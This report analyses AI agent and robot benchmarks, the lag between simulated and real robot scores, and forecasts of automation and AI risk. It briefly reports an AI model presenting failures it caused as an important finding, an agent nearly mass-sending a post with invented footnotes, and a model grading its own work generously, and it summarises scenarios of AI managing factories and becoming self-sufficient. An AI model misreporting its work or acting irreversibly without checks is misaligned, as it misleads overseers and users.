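Faulty tasks account for a larger share of failures as agents improve. If 3% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they account for 9% of the failures of an agent that scores 66%, but 30% of the failures of one that scores 90%. Small differences between high-scoring agents may therefore reflect the benchmark's faults more than the agents' skill. Strict rules could cause the same problem in robot benchmarks. Under Hickok's two-inch rule, a robot fails if it leaves a cup two and a half inches from its neighbour, even though most people would accept that placement.

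Other faults can raise scores, as when published tasks end up in an agent's training data or an agent with web access looks up answers during the test. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they couldn't count the runs that a benchmark wrongly passed. Even so, the known errors are far too small to explain a fall from 83.5% to 20.6%.

### Longer and messier tasks

The 20.6% comes from *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark that XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) built because high scores on short tasks overstated progress. Its 108 tasks take people a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original OSWorld's median of two minutes.

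One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must follow a tutorial, pick the right amount out of messy receipts, trace an order through email and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, an email arrives that changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user, who is played by another AI model.

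Opus 4.8 was the best agent in the first round of tests. It fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit for checkpoints, which averaged about 27 per task. No agent completed more than a tiny share of the longest tasks.

Even so, 20.6% is much higher than the rate you would get by multiplying the success rates of short tasks. If a 1.6-hour task were 48 two-minute tasks in a row, each with an 83.5% chance of success, an agent would complete about one in 6,000. Mistakes on a computer often do no lasting harm, and many steps in a long task are probably easier than a typical OSWorld task. Multiplying success rates is therefore a poor guide where mistakes are easy to reverse.

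The agents rarely failed at clicking or typing. XLANG Lab found that they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived mid-task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped checks. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 122 runs that really had failed, where planning and checking problems outnumbered problems with carrying out actions. GPT-6 Astra showed similar weaknesses when it controlled robots, such as losing track of an open fridge, and an accurate simulator would not remove them.

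Task length alone doesn't cause agents to fail. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which agents play long runs of Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, by clicking through them without help. Within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

The researchers suspected that the models knew the game from training, because it is nearly a decade old, so they also tested them on a sequel released in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs of the sequel and 17% of the original, while the best human players win about 95% and 85%. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but the models were clearly not relying only on memory.

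Games have fixed rules and a clear ending, but someone filing an expense claim may have to deal with missing facts or an email that changes the goal. Simulated chores are closer to games. The BEHAVIOR benchmark, for example, gives each chore an exact list of goal conditions, which a person who asks a robot to "tidy up a bit" does not provide.

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 are already rising. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its speed. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* quotes OpenAI's figure of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. These are probably partial-credit scores, so a forecaster should compare them with June's 54.8%, not the 20.6%.

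Test set-ups also vary. Most of the official tests let agents use only the screen, mouse and keyboard, but the system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) can also run typed commands on the virtual machine. The same AI model did the tasks, simulated the user and judged the parts that a program can't check. Its judgments affect only about 12% of the total score, but a model may score its own work too generously.

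### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI agents can do freelance projects that somebody once paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs from 240 projects in fields including 3D modelling, architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. People compare each AI result with the professional's, and the agent succeeds only if they judge its work to be at least as good.

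The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026 Fable 5 had the best result, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, and The Decoder both give 16.1%. Either figure is about six times the launch result.

Three models have scores on more than one of these tests.

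| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, full completion | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not given | about 13% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85% | not given | 15.8% |

The tests rank the models they share in the same order, but the scores are far apart. OSWorld-Verified also understates Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. Fable 5 leads by only 1.5 points there, yet it completed almost twice as many freelance projects. When scores are already close to the maximum, they can stop rising even as ability at real work doubles.

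Two tests that both look realistic can disagree almost as badly. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, also has graders compare AI work with that of human professionals, on tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 matched the professionals on GDPval but succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%) in the Remote Labor Index. The most likely reason is that the tests cover different work. Many freelance projects require 3D models, drawings, video or audio, which AI models handle less well than documents and spreadsheets. Someone forecasting office automation from GDPval alone would have missed this weakness.

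Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, giving them 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee, and got one attempt without human help. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

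GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that would have been hard to catch without an expert. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their word limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six newer models also did not meet Epoch's standard for employees. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's overall index of benchmark results.

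These scores may understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. A test that drops each task once AI masters it will always make AI look unable to do the whole job. The test also has only 11 tasks, all from one small research organization, so it is better evidence that AI falls short than of how far it falls short.

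### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds in a single attempt, which doesn't show whether it fails at the same tasks every time. Suppose two agents score 80%. The first always completes four-fifths of the tasks and never completes the rest, while the second has an 80% chance at every task. An employer can give the first agent only the tasks it always completes, just as a warehouse can send its robot only the easy items. The second agent has only an 11% chance of completing a given task ten times in a row.

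*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group.

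That drop probably exaggerates how inconsistent the models are in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. It also doesn't carry over directly to agents or robots, since each question needs only one reply and no tools.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking time helped much less with images than with text. Epoch AI's February 2026 article cites a finding by METR, an AI evaluation group, that agents' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when the task requires them to use a screen visually. Robots also depend on images, and even a perfect simulator would not improve a policy's visual perception.

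### Slow adoption is weak evidence about ability

AI's small effect on the economy so far is weak evidence that benchmarks exaggerate, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Epoch AI's February article makes this argument using GDPval, but GPT-5.2 was only about two months old at the time. Even if the model had been as capable as its score suggested, few firms could have tested it, changed how they work and shown the result in economic statistics that quickly.

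Liability and the cost of reorganizing can also keep firms from using a capable tool. To find out whether a benchmark overstates ability, researchers have to give the agent real work and judge the results, as the Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests do. Employers' caution did not affect these tests, so the agents' low scores show a real lack of ability.

Epoch adopted AI quickly where it was good enough, and now partly automates the chart-making that Fable 5.1 mastered. A hospital or a bank would probably adopt AI more slowly than a small organization that studies the technology.

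People can also adopt AI before it can do whole jobs. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, notes that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, although the best models still can't do Epoch's tasks alone. The use of robots will probably follow their rate of full success more closely than the use of chatbots has, because a flawed draft can save a writer time, while a robot that leaves a bed half made or drops a plate saves its owner much less.

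### How much of the robots' shortfall would remain

These results allow a rough estimate of what perfect physics would fix. Hickok's policies did 9 to 31 points worse on a physical arm. If simulation errors similarly lowered the success rate of a hypothetical policy by 10 to 30 points, a policy that succeeds in 80% of short simulated tasks would succeed in 50% to 70% of the same tasks on a real robot.

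Longer and messier tasks reduce success much more. Opus 4.8 went from 5.1 successes per failure on OSWorld-Verified to 0.26 on OSWorld 2.0, a drop by a factor of almost 20. If the policy's successes per failure fell by the same factor, it would score about 17% on long household chores in a perfect simulator. With the simulator's errors included, its real success rate on them would be between 5% and 11%.

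Most of the drop from 80% would therefore remain even if the physics were perfect. In this example, the share that remains is between 60% and 90%, depending on which cause one subtracts first. The gap between robots' scores on RLBench and BEHAVIOR, both simulated, is consistent with a large effect from causes other than physics.

The comparison has weaknesses, and they don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. An agent can easily copy a file before editing it, undo a bad change or try a button ten times. A robot can't as easily recover chopped food that it has dropped in a sink. Longer tasks should therefore reduce robots' performance more than that of computer-use agents, so the remaining share could be higher than the estimate.

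Some computer actions are also hard to reverse. During tests for Epoch AI's February article, an agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent a post with invented footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. The writer was watching closely enough to step in.

The estimate is probably too high for delicate work. It assumes that simulation errors account for 10 to 30 points of the gap between simulated and real scores, a range that comes from tasks where robots move rigid objects around a table. For inserting tubes or fitting connectors, inaccurate physics could account for most of the gap.

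Computer-use agents also have almost no equivalent of clumsiness. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right control on a crowded screen, according to eWeek's report of OpenAI's figures. It never managed to unscrew a bottle cap, in simulation or on a real robot. Better simulated physics would make benchmark scores reflect such failures correctly, but it wouldn't make the robot more dexterous.

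## How to estimate the lag and use it

The lag depends on how far real scores are below simulated ones and how fast real scores are rising. Paired tests can measure the gap reasonably well for short tasks, but the rate is much less certain. Published estimates of how fast simulated scores rise differ by a factor of ten, so the same gap means a lag of four months or nearly four years, depending on which estimate applies to real robots.

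### Converting a difference in scores into years

Successes per failure suit this calculation better than percentage points do, because they have no upper limit. Their natural logarithm, called the *log-odds*, is easier to put on a graph:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the success rate.

| Success rate | Successes per failure | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 0.14 | −1.96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
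| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 |

If developers multiply a robot's successes per failure by the same factor every year, its log-odds rise in a straight line. Suppose simulated scores follow the line *a* + *gt*, where *t* is time in years and *g* is the yearly gain. Real scores rise at the same pace but are lower by a gap *G*, so they follow *a* − *G* + *gt*. Simulation reaches a given level at time *T*, and real robots reach it when *a* − *G* + *gt* = *a* + *gT*. Solving for *t* gives *t* = *T* + *G*/*g*, so

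lag = *G* / *g*

This applies the same reasoning that converted a 20-point error in level into a lag of six months or a year, but on a scale with no ceiling.

The best support for using log-odds comes from Yang, Goh and colleagues (*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, 2026). They assumed that a policy's log-odds of success on a task equal its capability minus the task's difficulty, and estimated both from 395,092 simulated attempts by 44 policies on four benchmarks. To test this, they hid a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on other benchmarks. The predicted average scores were off by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 for predictions based on other policies' results on the same tasks.

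### A worked example

The gap in this example is invented, so the result is an illustration and not a forecast. RLBench scores rose from 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in 2025. In log-odds, that is a rise from −0.08 to 2.13, or 0.74 a year. Suppose that physical robots doing the same tasks are 1.5 log-odds behind. A simulated 80% would then correspond to a real 47%. That difference of 33 points is slightly larger than the worst overstatement Hickok found (31 points). The lag would be 1.5/0.74, or about two years.

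At the same pace, simulated scores would take another 3.3 years to rise from 89.4% to 99%, and 6.5 years to reach 99.9%. Physical robots would reach each level two years later, after 5.3 and 8.5 years. The sim-to-real gap therefore accounts for about a quarter of the 8.5 years physical robots would need to reach 99.9%.

A faster pace changes the estimated lag more. BEHAVIOR scores rose from 12.4% to 48.2% in eleven months, a log-odds gain of 1.88, or 2.05 a year. At that pace, the same gap of 1.5 would mean a lag of about nine months, though part of the rise probably won't repeat.

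Estimates from Yang, Goh and colleagues widen the range in both directions. The researchers report progress in Elo points, a unit from chess. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so 174 points equal 1 in log-odds. The average new policy improved by 171 points a year between December 2022 and October 2026. The best policy improved by about 70 points a year until June 2026 and by about 730 a year after that. The table applies each pace to the same example.

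| Pace taken from | Log-odds a year | Lag for a gap of 1.5 | From 89.4% to 99% | From 89.4% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, before June 2026 | 0.40 | 3.7 years | 6.1 years | 11.8 years |
| RLBench, 2022 to 2025 | 0.74 | 2.0 years | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| Average policy, 2022 to 2026 | 0.98 | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| BEHAVIOR, 2025 to 2026 | 2.05 | 9 months | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |
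| Best policy, since June 2026 | 4.20 | 4 months | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Raw scores have also risen faster since June. On RoboTwin 2.0's randomized scenes, the best average score stayed at 46% for more than a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. But the fastest pace is based on only a few months of data, and nobody knows whether it will last.

The choice of pace and reliability target therefore matters more than the size of the sim-to-real gap. At RLBench's pace, halving the gap makes the forecast one year earlier, while raising the target from 99% to 99.9% makes it more than three years later. The choice of benchmark matters even more, and starting from the wrong simulated tasks can cause a larger error than ignoring the sim-to-real gap. On Yang, Goh and colleagues' scale, the median RoboDojo task is harder than the median LIBERO task by about 7 in log-odds, nearly five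 times the gap assumed here.

### When simulated and real scores rise at different speeds

If the two lines have different slopes, the gap changes every year and so does the lag. Let simulated scores gain *g*ₛ a year and real scores *g*ᵣ, and let *G*₀ be today's gap. Then after *T* years

lag = [*G*₀ + (*g*ₛ − *g*ᵣ)*T*] / *g*ᵣ

The lag changes by *g*ₛ/*g*ᵣ − 1 years each year. If simulated scores improve twice as fast as real ones, the lag grows by a year every year. The table is based on a gap of 1.5 today and simulated progress at RLBench's pace.

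| Real gain a year | Lag today | Lag in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (half the simulated pace) | 4.1 years | 7.1 years |
| 0.74 (the same pace) | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 1.11 (one and a half times the pace) | 1.4 years | 4 months |

Different slopes can also mislead a forecaster who measures the lag from past data. Measured that way, the lag is the time since simulation reached the score that real robots have now. It equals the gap divided by the *simulated* pace, and it is two years in every row of the table. In the first row, forecasting that real robots will reach today's simulated score in two years would give a date two years too early.

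The effect can be large when simulated scores are rising quickly. Yang, Goh and colleagues estimate that, at the pace since June, the best policy will succeed at least half the time on 90% of RoboDojo's simulated tasks around September 2027. Physical robots would reach that level in early 2028 if real scores started 1.5 behind and rose equally fast, or in late 2031 if real scores rose only at the average policy's pace.

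Evidence on the pace of real-world progress is scarce, and the two most relevant studies point in opposite directions. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose AI models on the same pair of physical arms, using six RoboDojo tasks such as capping a pen and storing objects in a safe. Among models released from July to October 2026, the record score doubled every 54 days, a gain of at least 4.7 a year in log-odds, which is as fast as the recent pace in simulation. The scores can't keep doubling, since the best is already 48.4%. They also include partial credit, and few attempts finished the whole task. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models, graded the videos. The pace may also differ for specialized policies, which the study didn't test.

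*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) suggests a much slower pace for ordinary work. Based on thousands of workers' ratings of how well AI did tasks from the labor market, it estimates that the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that rate, going from 90% to 99% success would take seven to nine years, compared with just over three at RLBench's pace. The study covers AI in general, so it can't give a pace for robots, but it shows why forecasters shouldn't assume that scores on real work rise as fast as benchmark scores.

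### Time horizons

Many AI forecasts use time horizons instead of success rates. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve gives a 50% chance of success.

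That curve is a straight line in log-odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 99% of the time on tasks of about 36 seconds. A forecaster who takes a two-hour horizon to mean 99% reliability on two-hour tasks therefore overestimates the length of task the model can do that reliably by a factor of about 200.

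The lag formula also works for time horizons if the gap is counted in doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that agents' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software, but were growing at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a lag of just under two years, which matches METR's own estimate of about two. At one every seven months, METR's original figure for software, the lag would be more than three years.

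Driving improved most slowly of the areas METR compared. For Tesla's driver-assistance system, METR counted an hour without a driver takeover as success at an hour-long task, and found that the time horizon doubled about every 20 months. METR also collected RLBench scores, using the length of the demonstrations as the time a human needs, but it doesn't discuss a time horizon for robots.

BEHAVIOR gives a crude estimate of the horizon for simulated chores. The 50 chores common to both editions took human operators 6.6 minutes on average, and the 2026 winner completed nearly half of its attempts across all 100 chores, so its horizon was roughly six minutes. If β is also 0.6 for robots, which nobody has established, the 2025 winner's horizon was about 40 seconds, and a physical robot 1.5 behind the 2026 winner would have a horizon of about one minute. These horizons are based on how long people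 take by remote control, and most people would do the chores faster by hand.

METR acknowledges that a horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster. Horizon estimates are also imprecise. One of the method's main authors stresses in a note for METR that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had times measured from people doing them.

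The measure is weakest at the high success rates that paid physical work needs. According to the same note, some tasks are worth automating only at 98% success or more, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons do.

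METR also expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones, but doesn't know whether the two differ by a constant factor or in their rate of progress. For a forecaster, this is the same as the uncertainty about slopes. The lag is stable if the difference is a constant factor, but grows every year if progress on real tasks is slower.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars have the longest dated record of AI-controlled machines moving from demonstrations to paid work in places not built for them. According to Stanford HAI, Waymo's paid weekly trips in California grew from close to zero in mid-2023 to about 284,000 by late 2025. The total across five US cities was then about 450,000. More than a decade passed between Brooks's first ride in 2012 and any sizeable service, which then grew to this scale within two and a half years.

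Extrapolating from Waymo's ride numbers before 2023 would have missed the take-off, and extrapolating from the take-off would have overshot. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) describes a tenfold rise, from 50,000 weekly rides in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive predicted that the company would pass a million weekly rides by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). On 17 November a spokesperson still said "over half a million", according to FutureSearch. That is only a minimum, and rides have kept growing, but a million a week by December looks out of reach. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulator's data showing about 357,000 rides a week in California in September,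 a quarter more than in late 2025.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at Tesla for about five years, explains the long wait in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He calls progress in self-driving "a march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. Each nine adds about 2.3 to the log-odds of success, so on his description log-odds rise in a straight line with work. He recalls Tesla gaining two or three nines in his time there, which is 0.9 to 1.4 in log-odds a year, somewhat faster than RLBench. METR estimates slower progress for Tesla, with the distance between takeovers doubling every 20 months. At that rate, making takeovers ten times rarer takes five and a half years, compared with about two years on Karpathy's account. His figure is a loose recollection and METR's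 comes from surveys and apps that drivers chose to use, so the true pace could be anywhere in between.

Good reliability was also not enough to make a business. METR notes that Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, though outsiders can't tell exactly what the company counted. If the claim was even roughly right, Waymo reached that reliability at least six years before it had a sizeable service.

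Robots that handle objects will probably follow the same sequence as self-driving cars: impressive demonstrations, then a long stretch of slow gains in reliability, then fast growth where the service works. The number of years carries over less well, because a car that makes a mistake can kill someone, while a robot that drops a parcel usually wastes a few minutes of someone's time. At Karpathy's pace, a picking robot that works 90% of the time would need about two years to reach 99%, and a robotaxi that needed four more nines would take seven to ten. Warehouse robots could therefore go from demonstration to regular use much faster than cars did.

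Other differences suggest that household robots will be slower. Driving is a single task that mainly requires avoiding contact, while a household robot needs many skills, most of which depend on contact. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides in a few months, and one map then serves every rider in the city, whereas a map of a kitchen serves one customer. The driving record is therefore most useful for forecasting fleets that a single company runs in places it has prepared, and least useful for robots in private homes.

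### Why any estimate will be rough

The main problem is that hardly anyone runs the same real test twice. RoboDojo's simulated and physical leaderboards can't be used to measure the gap, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose different tasks for them. On 3 July 2026, π0.5 succeeded in 6.9% of simulated attempts and 12.8% of physical ones. Putting these scores into the formula gives a negative gap and a meaningless lag of minus eleven months, as if real robots were ahead of simulated ones.

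Even with matched tasks, small real tests leave the gap uncertain. The standard error of log-odds measured from *n* attempts is 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). With 50 physical attempts and a success rate near 50%, that is 0.28, so if the measured gap is 1.5, the true gap could easily be between 0.9 and 2.1. At RLBench's pace, that would mean a lag of 1.3 to 2.8 years. This error is modest compared with the uncertainty about the pace, and 200 attempts would halve it.

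Companies' own results are a worse basis for estimating the pace of progress. Companies tend to publish when they have good results, on tasks they have chosen, so their published results can improve faster than their robots do, which makes the estimated lag too short. Changing to a harder test can have the opposite effect. Figure went from testing its robot in places where it had trained to testing it in homes it had never seen, so a forecaster who put the two results in one series would underestimate Figure's progress.

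The straight line may also bend near the top. AutoLab and Anyverse's robot never completed 12 of BEHAVIOR's 100 chores in public runs, so its average couldn't pass 88% until it learned some of them. Real scores might also stay a fixed fraction of simulated ones. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of simulation-trained policies, the real score was about 86% of the simulated one in every round, while the gap in log-odds grew from 0.23 to 0.53. If the 86% ratio held all the way up, real robots could never score above 86%, and the lag for a target of 90% would be infinite. That is unlikely, since developers can add real training data, but we can't rule it out from scores between 30% and 75%.

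Repeating one test would reduce these problems more than a better formula would. Leet and colleagues already have a test with a fixed robot, six fixed tasks and 20 trials of each. If they ran every new generation of models and specialized policies on it, and built a matching simulation, they would have both the simulated and real-world curves within a few years. Forecasters could then measure the lag directly instead of assuming a pace.

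## What the lag changes in forecasts of automation and AI risk

Most published forecasts of advanced AI concern work done on a computer and use little or no evidence about robots, so a lag between simulated and real robots would not change them. Some of the same forecasters expect factories that run without people and AI systems that could survive without people to come next, and the lag would delay both.

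### How published forecasts treat physical work

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

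The main evidence for these dates is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The forecasters also extrapolate how much faster staff report working with AI, and what share of its research tasks Anthropic has automated. None of the methods they list uses data from robots, so the dates would stay the same even if household robots turned out to be twenty years away.

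The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), does include robots. In it, a fictional American company has a superintelligent AI by December 2027. The AI then manages the construction of factories in special economic zones, instructing human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the American and Chinese zones produce a million robots a month, so mass production follows superintelligence by about a year.

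The group estimated that pace from comparisons with other kinds of growth. A car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, countries converted civilian factories to make weapons in the Second World War, and some insects multiply in weeks. They concluded a self-contained robot economy would double in about a year. They assumed superintelligent designers would make the robots good enough, so the trouble today's robots have with tubes and connectors doesn't affect the dates.

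A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Factories installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and customers installed about 20,000 humanoids, by one manufacturer's estimate. The table shows how long it would take to reach 12 million a year from each starting point at different growth rates. The slowest is that of SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches, which rose 38% a year for eight years. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, calls that very high for any complex technology. The fastest is the growth rate of Waymo's weekly rides between 2024 and 2026.

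| Growth rate | From 600,000 industrial robots | From 20,000 humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| 38% a year | 9 years | 20 years |
| Doubling every year | 4 years | 9 years |
| Tenfold in 22 months | 2.4 years | 5 years |

*AI 2027* leaves three years, between 2025 and the end of 2028, for robot production to grow. Only the fastest rate, starting from industrial robots, would be quick enough, and most industrial robots can only repeat fixed movements. Humanoid production would have to grow more than eightfold every year. The scenario requires growth far outside these precedents, but they don't rule it out, because nobody has run a factory under a superintelligent manager with trillions of dollars to spend.

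Other writers put robots later in the sequence or assume they are easy to build. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide rapid industrial growth into three phases. In the first, people work under AI direction. In the second, machines build copies of themselves, and in the third, factories assemble products atom by atom. Clumsy robots would delay the second phase but not the first.

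AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI capable of cognitive work could also do physical work, because building the machinery is "relatively straightforward". It uses government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that fully automated production would double about once a year. That calculation may be sound, but it assumes AI can already do physical work, which Goldberg and Brooks think will take many years.

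#### A milestone that needs robots

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI discuss a milestone that does depend on robots. "Self-sufficient AI" means AI systems that could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every person died. They would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories that they depend on. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, and his median is fifty years.

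Lee's evidence is mostly about machines that worked well and then spread slowly. Six years before the conversation, he saw Starship's sidewalk delivery robots at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Cotra relies more on the expected rise in AI's general intelligence and on companies' efforts to automate physical and office work at the same time.

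Lee and Cotra disagree less about manufacturing than the forty-year difference suggests. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. If humanoid production started at 20,000 in 2025 and doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2040, 12 and 15 years later. Cotra thinks today's humanoids may already be the start of such a trend. Lee doesn't, because their hands are poor and they wear out too quickly.

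Unlike most forecasters, Brooks gives separate dates for when a robot will appear in a laboratory and when it will be on the market. In 2018 he predicted that a robot able to get around almost any US home would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He has since predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

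| Forecast | Evidence about robots | Delay between digital and physical ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | None | Outside the forecast |
| *AI 2027* | Car factories, wartime production, growth in nature | About 1 year from superintelligence to a million robots a month |
| Cotra | Production numbers, early general-purpose robots | Small, since both advance together |
| Lee | Delivery robots, self-driving cars | Possibly 40 years |
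| Brooks | Robots that his companies built and sold | At least 9 years from laboratory to affordable product (home robots) |

(Lee's figure assumes that AI has the necessary cognitive skills in ten years, which he says wouldn't surprise him.)

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. For example, they had expected AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%.

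In November 2026 the group was surprised by fast progress instead. METR's estimate implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and even the group's most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of that. Its forecasts of digital work were therefore too fast and then too slow within two years. The robot factories it forecast don't appear until 2028, so nobody can check that part yet.

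In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (August 2026), Brooks declared two of his robot forecasts correct eighteen months early. He had predicted that before 2028 robots would not physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or carry packages from a vehicle to inside the front door. He says nobody has reliably shown a robot doing even one of the elder-care tasks.

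Brooks's record is good evidence that robots arrive later than their promoters promise, but weaker evidence about how much later, because a forecast of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2079. He also grades his own forecasts, and some grades depend on definitions. For example, he doesn't count Waymo's cars as truly driverless, because remote staff sometimes advise them. He admits that the growth in Falcon 9 launches surprised him, so he can underestimate how fast hardware spreads once it works.

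Figure announced its trial in 30 real homes a month after Brooks wrote, in August, that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could cope with ordinary homes and that companies filmed their humanoids in "movie sets". One of those claims therefore already needs qualifying, although the rentals in Figure's trial were probably tidier than the homes Brooks has in mind.

Forecasts from robot companies have mostly been too early. Jensen Huang's prediction of human-level humanoids in 2026 has failed. Brooks also cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. If humanoid production doubled every year from 20,000 in 2025, manufacturers would have built about 1.3 million by the end of 2030. Even if every one went to a different American home, they would reach only 1% of households.

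Other executives are more cautious. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal quoted Pras Velagapudi, Agility Robotics' chief technology officer, saying his company was still working out how to build a humanoid that does useful work. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. These statements deserve more weight than the optimistic ones because the speakers' companies benefit from investor excitement.

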